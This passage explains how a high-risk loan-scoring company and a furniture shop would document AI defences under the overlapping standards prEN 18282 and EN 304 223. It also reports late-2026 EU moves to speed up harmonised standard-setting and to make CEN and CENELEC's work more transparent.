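The risk is greatest for companies with high-risk systems. The loan-scoring company would be a "provider" under prEN 18282 and a "Developer" under EN 304 223, and might have to document the same defence twice in different terms. If it can afford only one set of documents, it should write them for prEN 18282, which is likely to have legal effect. The furniture shop doesn't face this choice, because EN 304 223 is the better fit for a system that isn't high-risk.

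In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing a standard from six years to four and letting other standards bodies contribute (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Faster harmonised standards would reduce the need for voluntary ones to fill the gap, but if more organisations contribute, companies may have more documents to compare. In November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how CEN and CENELEC develop their AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).
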